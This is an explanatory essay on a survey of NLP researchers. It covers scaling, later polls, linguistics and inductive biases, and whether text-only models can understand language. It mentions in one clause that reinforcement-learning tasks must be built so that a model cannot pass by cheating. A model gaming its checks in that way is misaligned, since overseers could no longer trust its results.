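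Reports on such polls often conflate three claims: that scaling is enough, that it is useful, and that it gets too much attention. No statement in the survey was simply about usefulness. The closest was that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI, and 57% agreed with it. Only 17% thought that scaling existing techniques would be enough, so at least 40% must have considered large-scale modelling a significant step without considering scaling sufficient. Since 72% thought there was too much focus on scale, at least 29% must have held that view and also considered large-scale modelling a significant step towards AGI. These minimums ignore people who opted out of one statement or the other.

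The paper *Position* (2026), which argues that the way to AGI is through systems of cooperating agents, keeps usefulness and sufficiency apart in the same way. It accepts that scaling is effective but denies that a single ever-larger model will be enough, because each increase in size brings a smaller improvement. The evidence it cites is the "scaling laws", regularities in how a model's error at predicting text falls as computing power rises. In the simplest form,

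error = constant × (computing power)^(−b).

With b = 0.05, about the value OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, ten times the computing power reduces the error by 11%, and a thousand times reduces it by 29%. Returns diminish along the curve but never reach zero. The curve describes error in predicting text, so nobody can tell from it whether a 29% reduction would make a medical translation safe, which is the kind of question the survey's statement raised.

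Asked where the most influential advances of the next decade would come from, between 18% and 27% of respondents chose hardware and data scaling, while 33% chose problem formulation and task design, which respondents had on average expected to come third. Scaling's share was slightly larger than the share who thought scaling would be enough, as one would expect, since a person can think scaling will matter most for a decade without thinking it can do everything. Respondents could choose only one source, so those who chose task design did not necessarily doubt the value of scaling. Michael and colleagues take the result as a sign that many researchers wanted new ways of posing the field's problems.

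### What systems can do in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since the survey closed. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks that required it to choose experiments and interpret the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt among 24 human experts.

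The statement was about language, however, and chatbots remain unreliable at some ordinary language tasks. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) described a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Chatbots with that error rate are hard to call a practical solution for questions about where or when to vote. This does not refute the statement, because its deadline was 2100.

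Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. One likely cause of the gap is the way developers now train models. A model might attempt a mathematics problem 16 times and get it right twice. A program checks each attempt against the known answer, and training then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Repeated over many problems, this can teach a model to reason at length without anyone reading its work. The method also suits programming, because a computer can run and test the code.

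There is no such test for whether a summary is fair or a reply is tactful. Developers can ask people to rate the answers, but this is slow and expensive. A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence described the cost of employing thousands of human evaluators as a major bottleneck for scaling (AAAI, 2025). Many important problems in NLP lack such a test, and this matters more for a claim about "any" problem than the mathematics scores do. The results of Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that existing methods can extend to some open-ended tasks, since theirs left the choice of experiments open. Even so, the researchers could measure how well each attempt had done.

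### Old techniques or new ones

This progress supports the view of the 17% to the extent that the methods behind it were "established existing techniques" in the spring of 2022. The main methods in question are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, long reasoning before a model answers, and the use of tools such as calculators, search engines and databases.

All of these methods had precedents. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and the survey's statement on progress towards AGI listed it alongside language modelling as an example of recent large-scale work. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that large models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. The month before, OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3 to use a web browser. One can fairly say that the laboratories spent the next four years doing much more of what they already knew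 how to do. *From AGI to ASI* tends to support this view of long reasoning, because it counts the extra computing power a model uses while answering as part of scaling. Sutton's essay also fits this view, since reinforcement learning is a form of learning and long reasoning is something close to search.

The case for calling these methods new rests on the survey's word "established". In May 2022 the established method was to train a transformer to predict text, then prompt it or train it a little further for a particular task. Prompting for intermediate steps was four months old. Only that March, a team from Stanford and Google had described STaR, a way to train a model on its own successful reasoning. OpenAI did not release o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, until September 2024. A respondent who disagreed in 2022 because models could not yet reason through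 a long problem and nobody had an established way to teach them has little reason to retract that answer.

Michael and colleagues had already raised the issue in the 2023 version of their paper. They noted that more training data had brought further gains, but that leading models also used new techniques such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. *Position* draws the boundary differently, treating systems of cooperating agents as an alternative to scaling a single model.

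The stricter reading seems closer to the wording, because "established" would otherwise add nothing to "existing". On that reading, the progress since 2022 is little evidence for or against the statement, because laboratories enlarged their models and changed their methods together. A clean test would be to train a model by the methods of early 2022 with the computing power and data of 2026, then compare it with current systems, but no company has much reason to spend that much money on old methods. On the looser reading, the view of the 17% looks considerably more plausible than it did in 2022, although it still requires that the remaining problems can be solved without a new idea.

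The one-third of respondents who chose problem formulation and task design may have been partly right. Reinforcement learning of this kind works only if someone finds tasks whose answers a program can check and sets them up so that a model cannot pass by cheating, which is at least partly task design. The survey's categories overlap too much to settle who was right.

The setup around a model also still makes a large difference. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Brooks's point that human ingenuity tends to move elsewhere applies here.

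### Later polls

The AAAI panel, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics. Of those who answered a question on AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. This looks similar to the 2022 result, when 83% were against scaling, but the questions were too different for the seven-point drop to mean anything.

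| Survey | Technology in question | What it would have to achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Scaled-up established techniques, with the resources of a century | Practically solve any important NLP problem | 17% agreed |
| AAAI, 2024–25 | Scaled-up current AI approaches | AGI | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Højer and colleagues, 2024–25 | Current systems based on language models | Be intelligent, in the respondent's own sense | 29% agreed |

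AGI may need abilities that have nothing to do with language. Among the AAAI respondents who answered questions about AI with a physical body, 75% said embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Someone who believes AGI must handle the physical world could think scaling is unlikely to produce it and still expect scaling to solve translation and summarisation. Others doubted that learning from data would be enough for reasoning. When asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% said at least half.

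Press reports blurred the wording further. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed "current AI approaches" to large language models and gave the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the group that answered on AGI was probably smaller than 475 and more interested in the subject than respondents overall. "Dead end" is also a different claim from "not enough", because a method can supply most of what AGI needs and still be unlikely to produce it alone.

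The panel gave specific reasons for doubt. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that even after the arrival of reasoning models, systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a humanlike structured memory of past events. The objection about planning is now the weakest of the three, because Claude Opus 5.5 planned its experiments so well in *TasteVal*.

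The 29% in the table comes from a poll of researchers in several fields that Højer and colleagues ran the same winter. Their respondents were less sceptical about "future systems based on a similar technology". Unlike the NLP survey's statement, that phrase allows for new methods and doesn't claim that the systems will solve everything. More than half thought current systems lacked reasoning, generalisation and adaptability, but only 32% thought they lacked the ability to solve specific problems in a familiar domain.

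Small changes of wording have produced much larger differences than seven points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two similar milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on employers adopting the machines.

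Polls from different years are also hard to compare because "existing" and "current" refer to whatever methods are in use at the time. By the winter of 2024–25, current approaches included models trained to reason at length, which few people in 2022 would have counted as established. If researchers keep adding methods, most experts could correctly say in every poll that current techniques are not enough, even as AI goes on to solve the problems they had in mind.

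## Whether language technology needs linguistics and built-in structure

Most respondents thought NLP would need more than scaled-up existing techniques, and many of them thought linguistics was part of what was missing. Half agreed that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and 51% agreed that some would require strong inductive biases designed by experts. On average, respondents had predicted that only 38% and 37% would agree. Michael and colleagues concluded that many researchers expected the trend towards networks that learn from data with few built-in assumptions to reverse.

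### One sentence, analysed and predicted

A linguist can analyse the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on and labels the relation. In a simplified tree, "keys" attaches to "are" as its subject, "cabinet" attaches to "keys" through "to", and "table" attaches to "are" through "on". A program that has the tree can find the subject, detect that it is plural and choose "are" over "is", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb.

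A semantic graph represents the meaning instead. In Abstract Meaning Representation, points stand for concepts, such as key and table, and labelled arrows stand for relations, such as location. Sentences with the same meaning should have the same graph, so "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "On the table are the keys to the cabinet" would share one. Trees and graphs are discrete, since a word either is the subject or is not. Linguists have annotated large collections of text with them. One scheme for grammar, Universal Dependencies, covers more than 150 languages, according to *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2024).

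An end-to-end language model goes from text to text without a separate step for grammar. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called a vector. The layers of the network repeatedly mix each word's vector with those of the words before it, and the model uses the result to calculate a probability for every possible next word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability of the word that came next in the text, without using labels for grammatical roles such as subject.

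To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model must have learned something about subjects. Counting short word sequences is not enough, because a sequence must be five words long to include both "keys" and "are", and even counts of longer sequences would fail if the phrase between them were longer. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one in all but a few test sentences of this type. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time.

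The test compares two verbs in the same sentence because the probability of a whole sentence doesn't reliably show whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

### Biases that experts design and biases that networks have anyway

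Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a system that learns from examples needs some inductive bias to choose among them. Suppose a learner sees "The dog will bark" become "Will the dog bark?" The rule could be to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark", which the first turns into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The learner's inductive bias determines which rule it prefers before it has seen a sentence like that.

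The survey's statement about "expert-designed strong inductive biases" gave three examples: universal grammar (the theory that people are born with principles limiting the grammars they can learn), symbolic systems, and basic computing operations inspired by human cognition. An engineer who believed in universal grammar might build a learner that could consider only rules about clauses, and not rules about which word comes first.

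Transformers have biases too, although nobody designed them to suit a theory of grammar. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of information locality, a preference for patterns among nearby words, which are common in human languages. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), their reply to 25 commentaries, describes such biases as soft. A soft bias makes some rules unlikely at the start, while a hard one excludes them. Suppose a learner gives a rule a 1% chance and then sees data that are 1,000 times as probable under that rule as under the alternatives. The odds go from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. If the learner had started at zero, no amount of data would have raised the probability.

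A "strong" bias could mean a hard one or a very heavy soft one, so respondents may have drawn the line in different places. The image-recognition design that Brooks mentioned, which applies the same filter at every position, is a borderline case. Experts designed it, but it contains very little knowledge about any particular object.

### Necessary for at least one problem

Both statements were about what would be necessary to solve "some important real-world problems or applications in NLP". Respondents could therefore agree because of a single problem, whereas scaling maximalism had to hold for every important problem. Someone who thought linguistics had nothing to offer a chatbot or a search engine could still agree if they thought it was needed for one language with very few speakers. "Reversal" is too strong a word for the result, since a researcher could expect end-to-end models to keep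 performing best on nearly every problem and still give the same answers.

However, "necessary" is a stronger word than "useful". If adding a parser (a program that produces syntax trees) raises a system's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the parser is useful, but it is necessary only if nothing else, such as more data, could achieve the same. The survey had no question about whether linguistic knowledge helps people build and test systems or understand how they work. People can believe that it does both and still doubt that any system needs a syntax tree inside it.

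### The third who wanted something else

Many of those who rejected scaling maximalism did not think linguistic structure was necessary either. Of the respondents who took a side, 83% disagreed that scaling would be enough, and 50% agreed that linguistic structure would be necessary. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, that leaves

83% − 50% = 33%

who rejected scaling maximalism without agreeing that linguistic structure was necessary.

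The share who held neither view could be larger, because some people may have both accepted scaling maximalism and thought linguistic structure was necessary. The two views don't necessarily conflict, since parsers and semantic graphs were also "established existing techniques" in 2022. If all 17% who accepted scaling maximalism held both views, the share who held neither would rise to 50%.

The two percentages have slightly different denominators because each excludes the people who opted out of that statement. If 10% opted out of the scaling statement and 5% opted out of the one on linguistic structure, the minimum would be 0.83 × 90 − 0.50 × 95, or about 27% of all respondents. If those rates were reversed, it would be about 34%. Opt-outs were below 20% for every statement, so the minimum would be about 16% if nearly 20% opted out of the scaling statement and nobody opted out of the other.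 "About a third" is a fair summary if the opt-out rates were similar.

The figures do not show what these respondents wanted instead. Some may have expected new learning algorithms or better ways of posing problems. Others may have wanted expert-designed biases with little connection to linguistics, such as rules of logic. The same subtraction for inductive bias gives 83 − 51 = 32%, but the two groups may not be the same people. The paper does not report how many respondents rejected all three views.

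### Languages with little text

The best argument that language technology needs linguistics is that scaling requires text, and most languages have little of it. Opitz and colleagues cite predictions that half of the world's spoken languages may be close to extinction. More computing power cannot make up for the missing text in a language that a few hundred people speak and rarely write. Developers working on such a language need to get more out of each sentence, and one way is to use knowledge of its grammar. Opitz and colleagues cite experiments in which using linguistic features in training, or dictionaries to create additional balanced data, improved results for languages with few resources.

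They also describe a problem with recognising speech in some languages of Canada, where a single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. A recogniser that uses the word as its basic unit keeps getting words that were not in its training data. Engineers have to know how the words are built to fix this, so a linguist is valuable. But the solution may only be a smaller unit of recognition, which is far less built-in structure than a universal grammar.

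Tanzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could translate a language using one linguist's grammar book instead of a large collection of text. The models could to some extent, but the largest did considerably worse than a linguist who did not know the language but had read the book. Opitz and colleagues count this in favour of linguistics, since a linguist wrote the book and a linguist had to judge the results. The study is stronger evidence that linguists' work can be indispensable than that models need built-in structure, because the models were given the grammar as ordinary text. The comparison with the linguist is two years old, and models have improved a great deal since.

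Another argument is that end-to-end models learn shortcuts that fail on sentences unlike their training data. There was already good evidence for this in 2018, when McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order instead of clauses, much like the learner that moves the first auxiliary. A researcher who knew this result in 2022 had reason to think that models would need the right bias built in.

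Later work undermined the result as an argument that built-in structure is necessary. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same data with a more realistic training objective, and these networks learned the rule based on clauses. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the networks learned it in a way that resembled Bayesian learning from indirect evidence. The new objective was a design choice, but it did not include a theory of how questions are formed.

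### Grammar that nobody put in

From the 1960s, many researchers expected formal grammars to become the basis of machine translation and question answering. Linguists would write the rules, because learning them from data seemed difficult or impossible. But these systems could not handle all the exceptions in ordinary language. Statistical methods did better from the late 1980s, though for a long time they struggled to improve on counting words and phrases. As late as 2011, a leading neural network generated text such as "the wild pasteured with consistent street forests", and its developers were pleased that its text was mostly grammatical.

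In 2015 the linguist Everaert and colleagues argued that a statistical learner without built-in formal structures could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Since then, several experiments have found that neural models track related dependencies, which link a question word to a gap later in the sentence.

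The fluency of current models is the simplest evidence that language technology doesn't need linguistics or built-in structure. A commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article states the position in its title, *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025). Opitz and colleagues, who defend the importance of linguistics, found no linguistic biases in the published training procedure for Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. They accept that explicit linguistic knowledge is not needed for high accuracy on all NLP tasks. For translation and question answering in languages with plenty of text, they describe the results of combining neural networks with symbolic methods as mixed.

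Critics reply that fluency may conceal a poor grasp of grammar. Murphy and colleagues argued that models capture regularities in text without inferring grammar as people do. In one test, they asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the intended answer and pointed out that the answer might change if the verb took its subject and object in a different order. Success or failure at such a puzzle is weak evidence about everyday language use, since people who speak perfectly well may find it confusing.

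Looking inside models gives better evidence. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that averages the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical structure but different content. The differences in content tend to cancel out, leaving a vector that approximates the structure. A similar average over sentences with the same content approximates the meaning. The researchers then removed each average from the sentence vectors and measured what was lost. Syntax and meaning were partly separable, even though the models had no explicit linguistic assumptions built in. Meaning was clearest in the middle layers, and syntax was present across a wider range of layers.

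Such measurements can mislead. A probe is a small program that tries to recover something, such as a dependency tree, from a model's vectors. Diego-Simon and colleagues point out in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) that researchers had mostly judged probes by average scores over large collections of text. A probe could do well on average by guessing that neighbouring words belong together. Futrell and Mahowald rely on probes and on experiments that change a model's internal state to see whether its output changes accordingly. They consider both more important than tests of a model's behaviour.

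Models also seem to have biases that suit human language without being specific to it. In 2024 Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on altered versions of English with patterns that no human language is thought to have. Every altered version was harder to learn than real English. Others dispute how much this shows, partly because models could still learn some of the altered languages fairly well.

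Someone who agreed with the survey's statement might cite these findings as support, since models appear to succeed by learning the structures that linguists described. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) argues that language models and generative theories, which explain sentences through formal rules and structures, are more compatible than they appear. Futrell and Mahowald agree that it would be a striking victory for those theories if a network with few biases arrived at the same structures. But the statement specified "discrete" representations, and a model's vectors are continuous. More importantly for engineers, nobody has to build in structure that a network can learn by itself.

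The case for necessity is therefore much weaker than it was in 2022 for English and other languages with plenty of text. It remains open for languages with very little text, and the statement could still prove true because one important problem would be enough. The statement on expert-designed biases is in a similar position. Models now use calculators and run code, which are symbolic systems, but these are tools that a model learns to use, and they do not restrict what it can learn.

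### Useful to the people who build and study models

Opitz and colleagues argue more modestly that linguistics is no longer central to how developers build practical systems, but that the field would be much poorer without it. Linguistics helps with evaluation, for example. One study of the automatic metrics that developers often use to score translations found that most did not sufficiently penalise reversed negation, so a translation that left out "not" could still score well. The researchers discovered this by grouping test sentences by linguistic feature, because an average score would have hidden the problem.

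Linguistics is also useful for explaining models. The test with the keys and the cabinet depends on knowing that a verb agrees with its subject, not with the nearest noun. Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who wants to explain a model's use of language will have to use the concepts of linguistic theory or reinvent them. For the opposite view, that there may be no simple explanation to find, they quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said of recognising pedestrians that if there were simple rules for it, someone would have solved the problem long ago. They think this pessimism has contributed to the distance between linguists and model developers.

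Better models do not weaken this claim in the way they weaken the claim that linguistics is necessary. A company may not need a theory of grammar to build a model, but it may want one when the model fails in one dialect and not another.

### Why so many wanted more interdisciplinary work

The largest majority of the four, 82%, favored giving higher priority to insights and methods from other sciences. Respondents had predicted 53% on average. Among academics, 85% agreed. The statement listed sociolinguistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction as examples, so someone could agree because they wanted better studies of how people use chatbots. Since only 50% agreed that linguistic structure was necessary, at least 32% must have agreed with this statement but not that one, ignoring differences in opt-outs.

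Researchers' citations had not reflected this view. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 77,000 NLP papers and 3.1 million citations from them, using an index that is higher when a field spreads its citations over more subjects. NLP's score fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest on record. Fewer than 8% of the citations were to linguistics and fewer than 3% to psychology.

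Michael and colleagues suggest that the survey answers may have been "a form of wishful thinking". Researchers doubted that scale would be enough and thought the field focused too much on benchmarks, so they hoped other sciences would have something better. But few may have known how to get useful results from those sciences. If so, the field lacks knowledge and tools, and telling NLP researchers that linguistics matters would change little, because most already agree.

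A simpler explanation is that the statement was about what "NLP researchers should" do, so respondents could agree without spending time reading about sociolinguistics themselves. Researchers also answer to reviewers and employers, who may reward a higher benchmark score more reliably than an idea borrowed from another field. These explanations are compatible, and the survey provides no way to choose between them.

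### How to judge the forecast for 2030

Respondents also considered a forecast that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably take "clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results" in the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. They predicted that 42% would agree, but 61% did. Michael and colleagues found this result particularly surprising because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet the standard. In their view, those systems took little more from cognitive science than rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all much more than 50 years old.

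Whether the forecast comes true depends largely on whether connectionism counts. Psychologists were among the leaders of this movement of the 1980s and 1990s, which modelled thought and language with networks of simple connected units. Futrell and Mahowald call it the most important forerunner of modern language models. It falls within the 50 years whether one counts back from 2022 or from 2030. If drawing on connectionism is enough, almost any neural language model would satisfy the forecast, so it was already safe when respondents made it.

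But "specific, non-trivial results" suggests something narrower, such as a finding about how children learn grammar that led engineers to change a model's design. The forecast looks unlikely to come true on that reading. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) describes the role of linguistic theories in current model development as "little or absent". A new design could become popular in four years, but it would also have to collect citations quickly.

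A fair test would specify before 2030 whether "most-cited" means citations received during that year or the total up to then, which would favour older systems such as BERT. Judges could then read the five papers and look for a design choice that the developers justify with a particular finding from linguistics or cognitive science. This may not work for commercial models, since companies often publish little about their methods. A failed forecast would not prove the 61% wrong, because they agreed only that the outcome was "likely", and someone who gave it a 60% chance of happening also gave it a 40% chance of not happening.

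## Whether a language model could understand language

Respondents split almost evenly on whether a language model could understand language, which is a separate question from whether it needs linguistic structure to work. In the survey, 51% agreed that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". On average, respondents predicted that 49% would agree.

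### A claim about what is possible

This statement would be true if even one possible model trained only on text could understand language. The model could have any design and use any amount of text and computing power, whereas the statement on scaling allowed only existing techniques and this century's resources. Respondents who disagreed had to think that no such model could ever understand language in any non-trivial sense. Nearly half took this strong position, though some disagreed only weakly.

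A respondent could therefore agree and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. The abstract of the survey paper omits this distinction and reports a split over "whether language models understand language". The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree* kept the word "could" but applied it to "models like GPT-3", and wrote that the other 49% "see no signs of this". Signs would have to come from existing systems, but someone impressed by GPT-3 might still have disagreed because of an argument that text can never be enough, and someone who saw no signs might have agreed. Some respondents may also have answered about the models of 2022, since Michael and colleagues suspect that people answering quickly sometimes replaced a hard question with an easier one.

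### What images and sensors would add

Agreement rose to 67% for a multimodal model, which could also learn from images or from a robot's sensors and motors, compared with a predicted 60%. Anyone who thinks text is enough should accept this statement too, because a multimodal model could ignore the extra data. If respondents were consistent in this way, then excluding those who opted out, 51% accepted both statements, 16% accepted only the multimodal one and 33% rejected both.

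The 16% seem to have thought that text-only models lack grounding, a connection between words and something outside language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Stevan Harnad's 1990 comparison to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown words. A picture of a horse next to the word for "horse" would connect that word to something outside the dictionary.

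But this kind of grounding satisfied only about a third of the sceptics (16 of the 49 percentage points). The rest still disagreed when the statement included images, sensors and motors. The survey did not ask why, but they may have thought that understanding requires consciousness, a life among other people, or something other than a generative model.

The boundary between text and other data is also less clear than the two statements suggest. A photograph of a horse reaches a model as a list of numbers, which someone could type into a text file. Defenders of grounding would probably answer that the origin of the data matters, because light from a real horse determined those numbers, while a writer chose the words in a description. But the writer had presumably seen a horse, so the description also depends indirectly on real horses.

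### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known case that text alone is not enough for a model to learn to understand language. Their argument has four steps.

1. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between form and what people intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
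2. A language model's training data consist only of form.
3. A learner who does not already know the language cannot work out from form alone what it is about. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.
4. A system that has not learned meaning will eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test of how it uses language.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange text messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and follows the conversation for as long as it likes, then cuts B off and answers in B's place. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. In another version, a bear is chasing A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks for advice. The octopus has never encountered bears, coconuts or anything else on the islands except through text, so Bender and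 Koller expect it to fall back on vague replies that make A suspicious.

John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine following rules would not be thinking even if nobody could tell its conversation from a person's. Bender and Koller's claim seems easier to test, because they expect the machine to make mistakes in conversation.

### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

Some philosophers reject the definition of meaning in the first step. According to conceptual role semantics, what a word means depends at least partly on how it relates to other words. On this view, knowing what "aunt" means is largely knowing that an aunt is a woman, has a niece or nephew, and is usually the sister of a parent. Text is full of such relations, and Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning in this way.

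*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models capture the relations but denies that this gives them meaning. Sensory experience and social norms give people's concepts their roles, and a model has only the traces these leave in writing. A person can check the sentence "Snow is white" by looking at snow, but a model, on this account, has only sentences to work with.

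This argument is persuasive for words like "itchy" or "lavender", but much less so for "mortgage" or "prime number", since people also learn most of what they know about those through language. The survey's statement referred only to understanding in "some non-trivial sense", so competence with the second kind of word might have been enough for respondents to agree.

Bender and Koller emphasize what people intend, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates linguistic meaning, which an expression has in every context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to convey by it. "It's cold in here" always describes the temperature, but a guest may say it to get a window closed. A model without intentions could not mean anything by its own sentences, though it might still know the linguistic meaning of the sentences people send it.

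### Learning what the text leaves out

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, his 2020 rebuttal, Julian Michael objects that learners often recover things that are absent from their data. Hidden Markov models, for example, can infer a pattern of unseen states from the outputs alone. They do not learn what the states are called, but a few labelled examples can supply the names. (The method works partly because its designers have already told it what kind of hidden pattern to look for.)

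Michael's best example is about colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word belongs on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. It does not know what any of those six words refers to. It then climbs ashore, and A shows it examples of all six. Now it can pick out every colour it has read about, including lavender, which nobody has ever shown it. Michael says it learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land".

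Bender largely granted the point in an online discussion of the paper, saying that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could in principle combine it with the structure of text to get "a long ways". This weakens the argument's conclusion to the claim that text may lack something that understanding requires. The missing part could be very small, and might even be a general inductive bias, such as an expectation that different things tend to have different names.

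Bender and Koller's second example was a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They argued that it could never learn to run a program, because code does not state its results. But programmers also write unit tests, short checks that specify what a piece of code should return. If a test calls a squaring function with the number 3, the expected answer that follows is almost certainly 9. Bender and Koller replied that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret such tests, which would be a form of partial grounding. Michael doubts that this is necessary, since the model already predicts what comes next.

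The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts has argued that ordinary sentences may contain similar clues if people write true things more often than false ones. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts and five co-authors considered whether a language model could understand language. They thought it far from obvious that this kind of training could produce understanding, but they knew of no definitive reason why it could not, and concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature".

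### What has been proved

Whether unit tests contain enough information is partly a mathematical question. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied a learner that can consult an oracle, an imaginary source that is always right. The learner names two expressions, e and e′, and a context κ, meaning the text around them. The oracle's answer is

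ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

No real collection of code is this informative. The learner must use the answers to give each expression a representation. For the purposes of the proof, it understands the language if a second program, with no access to the oracle, can tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

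The learner can succeed if the language is "strongly transparent", which means that each expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Arithmetic without variables is an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. The first match for both "2+2" and "1+3" might be "4", so they get the same number. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself, which counts as a match.

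The proof fails once an expression's value can change with context, as the values of variables do in code and those of pronouns do in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which short programs check whether a number n is below a hidden limit M. In each language, M is either a particular number or infinite. The learner can ask whether the check succeeds for n = 10, for n = 1,000 and so on. If it always does, M may be infinite or just larger than any n the learner has tried. The learner must stop after finitely many questions, so it will represent the check the same way in both cases and be wrong in one. Therefore, no procedure works for every language in the family.

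This limit is real, and more impressive because the oracle is generous, but it is weaker evidence against text-only understanding than it may seem. A person who could run the programs on any numbers they liked would get the same yes or no answers and be just as uncertain about M. The difficulty comes from having finite evidence, and learning from something other than text would not necessarily remove it. The theorem also requires perfect success in every language of the family, a standard nobody applies to a person who understands English. In the model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of "The dog is asleep" depends on the dog. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

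People can also disagree about what the positive result shows. The successful learner can identify which arithmetic expressions are equal, but nothing in its representations links "4" to four apples. Someone who thinks meaning lies in the relations between expressions could say that it understands arithmetic, while someone who thinks meaning requires a link to things in the world would say that it has only sorted strings into groups.

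### What a test can show

Bender and Koller tried their bear prompts and some simple arithmetic on GPT-2. Its advice was mostly incoherent and it failed the arithmetic, which they argued no pure language model could do. The blogger Gwern Branwen then gave several of the prompts to GPT-3, which also learned only from text, and it got the arithmetic right, so their claim about arithmetic was wrong. GPT-3 gave reasonable advice about the bear only after careful prompting. Michael counts this partly in Bender and Koller's favour, since someone running from a bear needs useful advice without having to prompt carefully for it.

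Their broader claim is hard to refute, because it is only that some test would expose the model, and a model that passed a thousand tests could still fail the next. Failures can also mislead. When Allyson Ettinger asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a ___", its first choice was "robin" and its second was "bird". BERT may not have understood "not", but it had also been trained to predict probable words rather than make true statements, and a false statement can be more common in writing than a true one. For example, people have probably written "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk".

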